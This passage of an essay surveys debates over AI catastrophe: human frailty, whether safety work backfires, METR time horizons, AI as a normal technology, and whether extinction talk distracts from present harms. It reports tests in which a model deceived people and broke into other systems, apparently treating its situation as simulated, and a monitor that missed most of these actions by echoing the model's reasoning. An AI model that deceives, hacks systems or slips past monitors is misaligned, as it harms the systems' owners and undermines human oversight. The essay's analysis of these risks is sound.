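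AI developers could adopt most of these habits, but a carrier's crew has the advantage of practicing the same operations thousands of times, while a developer replaces its model every few months with one that may behave differently. But a developer can often loosen the coupling, for example by disconnecting a test from the internet or making an agent wait for approval before a risky action, whereas a pilot about to land cannot wait for long.

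Perrow also warned that extra safeguards can add to the complexity. Anthropic found an example when it ran one of its automated monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. The monitor was supposed to be an independent check, but it repeated the model's mistake. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these incidents reliably. Perrow was right that a second safeguard may fail along with the first, but the newer monitors suggest that developers can learn from such a failure.

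### Is the danger in people and not in AI?

If the danger comes from rushed releases and badly configured tests, perhaps AI is not really the problem. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Swoboda and colleagues call this line of thought the Argument from Human Frailty, and in outline it runs as follows:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, such as recklessness, selfishness or lack of foresight.
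2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing those frailties.
3. They have good reasons to do this anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

Defenders of the unforeseeable-risks argument can accept much of this, since they too blame carelessness. Swoboda and colleagues agree that people could prevent many serious AI risks by addressing familiar human failings, but they don't think the conclusion follows. To know which failings matter most, someone has to study how a disaster might happen. A laboratory that had never considered whether a model might leave its test environment would have little reason to check the connection.

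They also doubt that every case depends on human frailty. AI systems increasingly help with AI research, so some dangerous decisions may not be directly attributable to a person. Stretching "frailty" to include carelessness in delegating that research would make the first premise trivial. Finally, people may not be able to overcome their frailties well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. It would be odd to rely on human foresight alone when the experts' foresight is in such doubt.

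Anthropic put several models through a simulated version of the misconfigured exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system, in 82% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 12%. The percentages are uncertain, partly because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and the models that misbehaved generally stated, correctly, that the situation was fake. But the human mistake was the same in each case, and the models responded to it very differently. The danger therefore came from the mistake and the model together, and a developer can reduce it by improving either the model or the precautions around it.

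### Could safety work make the eventual failure worse?

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept that AI could destroy humanity but argue that this may be a reason *not* to make it safer.

They imagine someone watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but it won't stop her from falling eventually. If she falls now she may break an ankle, and if she falls later she may die, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk. The argument about AI has the same four premises:

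1. A serious failure of AI safety will certainly happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will probably be.
3. Safety measures will probably make AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Suppose an AI failure today would kill 10,000 people, and one in ten years, when systems are much stronger, would kill a million. A measure that only postpones the failure for ten years would lead to 990,000 more deaths. A measure that stops the failure today would reduce expected deaths only if it had a better than 99% chance of also preventing the later one.

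Cappelen and colleagues don't object to safety measures in general. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous. They present their argument as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to identify the false premise.

An optimist would reject the first one, arguing that safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people, and because near-perfect safety requires far more precision than destruction does. Even if AI systems improved safety as fast as they became more dangerous, a brief lapse could be enough to cause disaster. These are good reasons to think failure is likely, but they don't make it certain, because if the annual risk shrinks fast enough, the cumulative risk stays below 100%.

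The third premise is more vulnerable because it assumes that all safety measures help developers build stronger AI. Some measures hold development back instead. A careful developer that refuses to build a stronger model until it understands its present one, for example, keeps AI weaker for longer. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that their argument might support banning some kinds of AI research or restricting hardware. The argument is therefore a good objection to safety work that mainly helps companies build stronger systems sooner, but it is a weak defense of careless development.

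Careful developers may also discover failures earlier. If Anthropic had never searched its old transcripts, its models would still have broken into those systems, but nobody there would have known to fix the problem before building stronger models. This kind of monitoring reveals the first small failure after it has happened but does not postpone it.

Cappelen and colleagues concede that some measures both prevent a fall and soften it, such as handles fixed to the rock, which make the climb easier and give the climber something to grab if she slips. Containment could work similarly for AI, since it makes some accidents less likely and limits how far the others spread.

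Cappelen and colleagues also discuss a case in which delaying the first disaster is clearly right. A terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it means that the first disaster is the larger one in the town, but 2,000 more people survive. They reply that an AI catastrophe, unlike the attacks on the town and city, is not inevitable, and that a small early disaster might frighten people into preventing a larger one. But the small disaster might also be forgotten. Anyone who withheld a safeguard for that reason would be accepting certain deaths now in the hope that other people would respond by preventing a larger disaster.

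## Will human-level AI arrive, and spread, fast enough to be dangerous?

The case against careless development is urgent only if someone is likely to build human-level AI and it would spread faster than people could adapt to it. Some skeptics doubt that present methods, or any methods, can produce such a system. Others expect AI to become very capable but think it will change the world over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to find and fix most problems.

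### What language models supposedly can't do

Yann LeCun, who expects engineers to make AI safe as they develop it, also thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through her eyes as a large language model gets from its training text. She has learned that cups fall off tables and that a toy under a blanket still exists. Text contains little of this knowledge because people rarely need to write it down.

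He also argues that errors accumulate because a language model writes its answer one piece at a time. If it has a 0.1% chance of going irretrievably wrong at each word, it will write 1,000 words safely about 37% of the time, but 10,000 words less than once in 10,000 attempts.

The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks do well on problems resembling their training data and fail unpredictably on others. He doubts that more data will fix this and thinks a reliable system would have to combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules.

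Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), blames decades of failed predictions on mistaken ideas about intelligence. People take success at one narrow task for a step toward general intelligence. They assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines, although chess is much easier to automate than clearing a table. They describe programs with words like "understand" and then believe the description. They also treat intelligence as something a brain could have without a body.

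AI's mathematical results in 2026 are hard to reconcile with some of these doubts. In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. Lance Fortnow described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic reported that its model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, a system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, who posed it with Andris Ambainis, wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The models can't have copied these answers from their training data, because nobody knew them.

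A long proof is also useless if one essential step is wrong, so LeCun's calculation can't be right about these systems. The calculation assumes that a model never notices a mistake, but present systems check their work and go back. Marcus can fairly point out that proof checkers did much of the checking, and that they are the kind of rule-following program he wanted to add. But his proposal was advice about how to build a capable system, and developers have followed it.

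The proofs have no bearing on LeCun's point about the physical world, and they fit Mitchell's second point fairly well. Mathematics is hard for people, but a machine can practice it endlessly and get immediate feedback on whether it succeeded.

### How long a task can AI finish?

The evaluator METR measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, has each model attempt the same ones, and fits a curve to find the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%.

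In March 2025, AI models could do tasks that take a person about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put this time horizon at up to 27 hours for public models, or more than three working days, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. If the trend held until late 2027, models could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

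Even people who follow these figures closely have trouble forecasting them. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (with a wide uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours), and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. The November figure was close to her original guess, but METR had added harder tasks by then, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

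The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so models advanced quickly through that range. Going from 30 minutes to five hours was much harder than going from three minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress was therefore less impressive than it looked, but this doesn't explain away the recent gains, which are all on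 longer tasks.

A company cannot rely on a model with a 27-hour horizon to finish three days' work unsupervised, because the model has only a 50% chance of completing a task that long. METR (2026) warned in a January note that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. If the model is equally likely to fail in each hour of work, it has an 80% chance of finishing a task of about nine hours, and a 98% chance only for tasks under 50 minutes.

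METR's test tasks are also "cleaner" than most paid work, and AI agents do worse on messy tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, an extrapolated horizon of eight hours would correspond to a measured horizon of about 15 minutes.

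If the horizon for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of only a year and a half. But Naam found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the trend, so the gap was widening. This is the best evidence the skeptics have, though it covers only four months.

It also fits what researchers know about how models improve. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models on vast numbers of attempts. Judgment is harder to train this way. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical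 arguments. But they are improving even at judgment tasks. METR rated the newest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

### Is human-level AI impossible or undefined?

Some critics think no engineering advance could produce human-level AI. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system that keeps changing its own behavior as its surroundings change. They think that no mathematical model can reproduce such a system and that computers can run only mathematical models. Conversation is one of their main examples, because each remark changes the context for the next.

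An AI system could do most intellectual work, or a great deal of harm, without thinking as people do, even though critics may be right that nobody can reproduce a person in a computer. Aircraft fly without copying birds, and language models now hold long conversations about almost anything, although nobody ever wrote down the mathematics of conversation.

Iris van Rooij and colleagues published a proof in 2024 that is meant to be harder to rebut. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method she likes. She has to find a program that imitates human behavior only slightly better than chance. They prove that no method can reliably find one in a feasible amount of time. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. In effect, the engineer's method has to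 work for almost arbitrary patterns of behavior, but real human behavior has structure, and machine learning works by exploiting structure. Like Rice's theorem, the proof leaves open whether a method could work in the case people care about.

In 2026, Mueller made the simpler complaint that AGI is ill-defined. This has become more persuasive now that AI can prove famous conjectures but still struggles to design a useful test. Anyone who forecasts when AGI will arrive should first explain what would count. But the argument about unforeseeable risks doesn't depend on the term, because a model that can break into a hospital's network endangers the hospital whether or not people call it AGI.

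### Has anyone seen the chain begin?

In the classic story of AI catastrophe, self-improvement leads to superintelligence, which leads to lethal misalignment. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compares each step with the evidence and concludes that none has been observed. In self-improvement experiments, modest gains leveled off after a cycle or two. Human researchers came up with every major new design between 2023 and 2025. Progress was also getting more expensive, with annual research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

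The exam is a poor measure of diminishing returns, because a model that already gets about 90% of the questions right can't gain another 16 points. El Louadi also presents a graph in which AI's prediction error falls smoothly, with no sudden acceleration. But El Louadi calculated the line from the growth in computing power, using a known scaling law, rather than from measured errors, so it would have been smooth however the models had performed.

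The claim about self-improvement was reasonable in 2025 and is now out of date. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

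A small experiment also suggests that newer AI models speed up AI research. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants an older or a newer Claude model and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, so it can't show how much faster a whole laboratory works.

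AI can speed up research without causing the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described. If each improvement in AI helps researchers make a further improvement 60% as large, the gains shrink each time and add up to two and a half times the first improvement. If each improvement instead leads to another at least as large, the process continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part outsiders would most need to see.

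El Louadi is still right that no AI system has taken control of anything important or tried to destroy humanity. How reassuring this is depends on how long either has been possible. El Louadi counts sixty years since Good's article, but for nearly all of that time no computer could have done either. Similarly, the fact that nobody had set off an atomic bomb by 1940 was little guide to the next ten years.

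### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a new AI ability in the laboratory quickly changes the world outside. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. Their skepticism doesn't depend on AI failing to improve. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, some of them warmed to the essay, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these readers might not have understood it.

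Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the argument, separates four stages, each with its own obstacles:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a method | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Turning it into products | An AI code editor | A model that can do something may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
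| Adaptation | Highly personalized software | Organizations, laws and habits have to change |

The last stage can take longest. When factories first got electricity, many owners simply replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories around many small motors.

Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Experiences like this make hospitals wary of new tools. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers needed experience on real roads to improve them, but couldn't safely get much of it until the cars had improved.

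Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors 10,000 years ago, but better technology gives them vastly more power. On this view, AI adds to the power of the people who use it. Extra intelligence may not help much in many fields, because events are too random. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

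If power is the real danger, people can limit a system's power without first giving it perfect values. They can audit the system before use, monitor it, and give it access only to what its task requires. For example, no developer can build a model that writes business emails but never phishing emails (which trick people into giving away passwords), because the two can look the same. But email providers can still filter suspicious messages, and browsers can block fraudulent sites.

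The break-ins during Anthropic's tests in 2026 partly support this approach, since simple isolation would have prevented them regardless of the models' values. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it, and these incidents happened during testing. Hospitals and factories may take decades to adopt a technology, but that delay doesn't prevent accidents in the laboratory.

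### Should governments restrict access?

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of this theory. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) pointed out that in May 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, American growth was average and unemployment was still under 5%. But he also comes close to the unforeseeable-risks argument. He considers AI abnormal because it develops abilities and risks that even its developers don't know about, and he concludes that governments may need to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

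Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, conceding that slow adoption does not protect against misuse. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to trust a new model, but an attacker can use it the day it comes out. The danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the model, and on how well society can cope with the attacks that succeed.

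They object to what they call extraordinary interventions, which have up to three features:

- They restrict activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has shown that it will happen.
- They restrict people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- They bypass the normal process of making laws, for example through emergency orders.

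The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Any precaution against unforeseen dangers has the first feature, because nobody can demonstrate a harm that nobody has thought of, but it need not have the others. For example, a legislature could require developers to isolate their tests, and if a model broke out of a badly isolated test, the developer would be directly responsible. The criteria are a better argument against restricting a tool that criminals might misuse than against requiring its developer to take care.

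Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons to show how much effort it would take to seriously restrict access to AI. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military action. This has worked to some extent because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because the methods are well known and openly available models are only months behind the best. Governments would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps even on which research people could publish.

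Their other comparison is with encryption. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and wanted a way to read everyone's private messages, arguing that criminals would use encryption to hide. It opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. The courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The case shows that a government can badly misjudge a technology with both good and bad uses, but not that this is happening with AI. Encryption mainly protects people, while a model that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

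Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb harm, adapt and recover, rather than impose restrictions. After malicious programs called worms began spreading across the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and fixed it faster. Automated tools such as fuzzers have long been better than unaided people at finding flaws, and defenders have benefited from these tools because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Governments could also guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

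Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this can be painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. They accept that restricting access for a few months could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

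Resilience is appealing when nobody can list the dangers, because a hospital that can treat patients without its computers can survive many kinds of failure. But most of the proposed measures address dangers people have already named, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases. And no society can recover from an existential catastrophe, so resilience helps only against dangers that do limited damage or develop slowly enough for people to respond.

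### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expected in 2025 that AI would begin to improve itself within two to ten years. It thinks the resulting systems would make most of Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurances irrelevant. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, starting with slow adoption. It argues that the boldest users set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals may have rejected AI tools for sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that asking a chatbot for a second opinion is a shallow kind of adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The adopters who matter most for a catastrophe,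 though, are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories can use a new model immediately, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their essay.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that learning from experience has a fixed speed limit. Self-driving cars needed two decades, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a system that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far less data. One reader objected that people may learn such skills quickly because evolution has already given them much of what they need, such as balance. Even if that explains why machines learn more slowly now, it doesn't show that they always must. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that there may be no sudden jump, but argues that continuous progress can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount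 Everest.

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that intelligence is too ill-defined to measure on a single scale. The AI Futures Project replies with a parody academic paper that "proves" no machine can be larger than a human, because size might mean height, weight or volume. People may disagree about whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but they agree that a jumbo jet is. The group also sees no reason why the best people today should be exactly at the limit of forecasting or persuasion. The same reader pointed out that human records tend to improve by smaller and smaller margins, so the limit might still be fairly close, but neither side has shown where it is.

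The disagreement about control is narrower than it looks. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and restricted access can work for systems near human level, and that this could gain valuable time, but it expects these measures to fail against much more capable systems. It compares the problem to that of a spy agency, which needs good locks but also has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy. More defensive AI wouldn't help if the defenders' systems were misaligned too.

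Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero, and they doubt that anyone can give it a meaningful probability. They contrast it with nuclear war, whose risk they think will stay uncertain however much people learn. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters of nuclear war also disagree widely, and that new facts could settle either question. It adds that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the possibility of a global COVID-19 pandemic because predicting one still required unproven assumptions. This example is a good reason not to treat uncertainty as safety, but it is only one case, and the group acknowledges that other feared disasters did not happen.

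The last dispute is about how early to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor see little use in planning for a world beyond the one they describe. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when nobody could have planned for computers. The AI Futures Project answers that even if the danger is 50 years away, people may regret not having acted sooner, as they now regret decades of careless antibiotic use. Still, both sides support transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and the AI Futures Project considers Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies".

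### Which observations would decide it?

New evidence may not settle the argument quickly. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree less about the technology than about how history works. They give the example of Henry Adams, an American historian who in the early 1900s extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Extending METR's curve by several years could lead to a similar mistake.

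Ordinary economic growth doesn't yet show which of the two views is right. The AI Futures Project expects self-improvement to begin inside AI companies, so its view could be right even if the rest of the economy had hardly changed. Another record on a programming test wouldn't show much either, because Narayanan and Kapoor already expect such records.

Better evidence would be whether AI becomes good at work that nobody can check automatically, especially choosing which research to pursue. If the horizon for real work inside AI companies began to grow as fast as it has on METR's tests, and each new model sped up research more than the last, the case for slow change would be much weaker. If models kept improving at programming for several more years but still needed people to choose the research, the AI Futures Project would have to revise its forecast.

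Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are also testable. A system that consistently beat teams of the best human forecasters at predicting elections would refute the one about forecasting. That would remove one reason for thinking that human ability is close to the limit, though it would not show that AI was about to escape control.

Their claims about control depend on how companies and attackers behave. They expect businesses to reject AI that they can't control well. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update, and millions of people kept using it. This is evidence against their view, though a chatbot that insults people is easier to forgive than one that loses a customer's money. Their case for resilience would be stronger if a model much better at hacking became widely available and defenders recovered within months, as they did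 after the early worms. It would be weaker if hospitals and power companies were still falling further behind attackers a year later.

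## Does talk of future catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics who make what Swoboda's team calls the Distraction Argument think that warnings about a future AI catastrophe make present harms harder to stop. While politicians debate extinction, an employer may be using software that rejects applicants because of their race, and a teenager may be finding fake pornographic images of herself online. The argument concerns the effects of the warnings, so it could be right even if the warnings were true.

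### The argument and the people who make it

Swoboda and colleagues pieced the argument together from editorials, interviews and blog posts:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype about AI and investment in it. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, helps AI companies turn public discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems.
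2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI is doing today.
3. It therefore distracts from that harm.

Few critics hold every part of the distraction argument. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* emphasized the race between nations to develop AI and the narrow group of executives and technologists who dominated the discussion. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru called the warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. David Thorstad, the philosopher who criticized the power-seeking theorems, said that politicians can use distant dangers to cover for their failure to deal with present ones.

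*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems. They take long-term risks seriously but think superintelligence gets far too much of the attention and money. AlgorithmWatch works on discrimination by algorithms, false information about elections, and the effects of data centers on nearby towns. Others who make this argument cite the loss of privacy. Gebru's institute studies the poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, on whom AI companies depend. She told TIME that many people prefer to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved. People have already suffered all these harms and can describe what happened to them.

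### Do the warnings have these effects?

As the warnings increased, funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT explains both increases, because it excited investors and alarmed researchers. They also doubt that executives owe their influence to talk of extinction, because tobacco and energy companies had plenty of influence over policy and used it to play down the dangers of their products.

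The evidence from legislation is mixed. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. But Bareis and colleagues point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. They also note that the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, which was meant to reduce the risk from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The legislature spent time on that bill before Newsom vetoed it.

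Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that a fellowship it funded placed a staff member with one of the four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of influence. Showing that it distracted from AI's present harms would also require knowing what the foundation would have done otherwise, because privacy campaigners lost nothing if the $336 million would have gone to malaria nets.

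The same difficulty affects the evidence on the other side. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that searches for AI ethics held steady or grew after the warnings of 2023, and that organizations working on present harms continued to receive funding. But interest might have grown faster without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the Distraction Argument is largely unsupported, which seems fair for 2023 and 2024, the years their examples come from. (One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so they are not entirely neutral.)

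### The headline experiments

Experiments can test one part of the argument, that reading about extinction makes people care less about biased software. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had another 4,800 Americans.

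Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about either existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

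The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't reduce ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 in the first experiment. In the third experiment, every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi were testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and three or four would pass the usual significance test by luck even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi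 write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more cautious than their title.

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people worry less about other harms. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, since participants answered right after reading. The ratings also left out the scarcity that worries critics, because participants could give every harm the highest score, while a legislature has to divide limited time among bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of how people come to treat AI as human, likewise concludes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

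Warnings of extinction may not even capture much public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not mobilized people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the messages dealt with people's own lives, such as their jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, even campaigners who care only about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

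### Whose interests do the warnings serve?

Some critics think the distraction is deliberate. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions. They argue that the values behind these movements go back to twentieth-century eugenics, and that people building AGI use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability for the harm their systems do to marginalized groups.

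Even if this history is right, it can't show that the danger is unreal. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were committed eugenicists, but correlation is still a valid statistical method. The history is more useful as a reason to ask whose suffering AI developers are likely to overlook. Gebru and Torres also recommend that researchers give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, for which they can write safety protocols. Defenders of the unforeseeable-risks argument could agree with much of that, because nobody knows how to write a safety protocol for a system that is supposed to do everything.

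Müller and Spielkamp object to how longtermists calculate the value of preventing extinction. If the future could hold a quadrillion people, a project that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a billion lives in expectation. By this reasoning, the project matters more than any hospital or civil rights law. Müller and Spielkamp reply that the probability is a guess and that a large expected benefit can't outweigh a person's basic rights. These are serious objections to longtermism, but a person can worry about extinction without being a longtermist. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. That 1% is also a guess, but the calculation doesn't count anyone who hasn't been born.

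*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a more commercial explanation. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints its buyers, but "deep hype" lasts longer because it promises to transform civilization at some indefinite date, so nobody can check the promise. Fear helps sustain it, since a technology that could end the world must be powerful, and the companies that warn about it look like responsible guardians. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, the largest private funding round for a technology start-up up to that time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded Worldcoin, which offers an identity system for a world full of AI, so he stands to profit both from AI and from a remedy for a problem it creates.

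The theory fits these facts, but it is hard to think of anything an investor could say about AGI that would count against it. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, opposes slowing AI down and has called the deaths that faster progress could have prevented "a form of murder", yet Belsunces Gonçalves counts his optimism as part of the same hype as the warnings. Belsunces Gonçalves also treats AGI as technically infeasible, largely on the authority of other skeptics, but AI's recent results in mathematics have made that harder to take for granted.

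### Useful to companies, and possibly true

Warnings of catastrophe can be useful to AI companies and still be true. The Independent's *The real reason companies are warning that AI is as bad as nuclear war* compares the companies that signed the 2023 statement on extinction to a burglar who lectures people about their locks, but adds that the danger is real.

A company's warning that AI could cause extinction is weaker evidence if the company has an interest in giving it. If the company would say the same thing regardless of what it believed, the warning is no evidence at all. People should then look to those with less at stake, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

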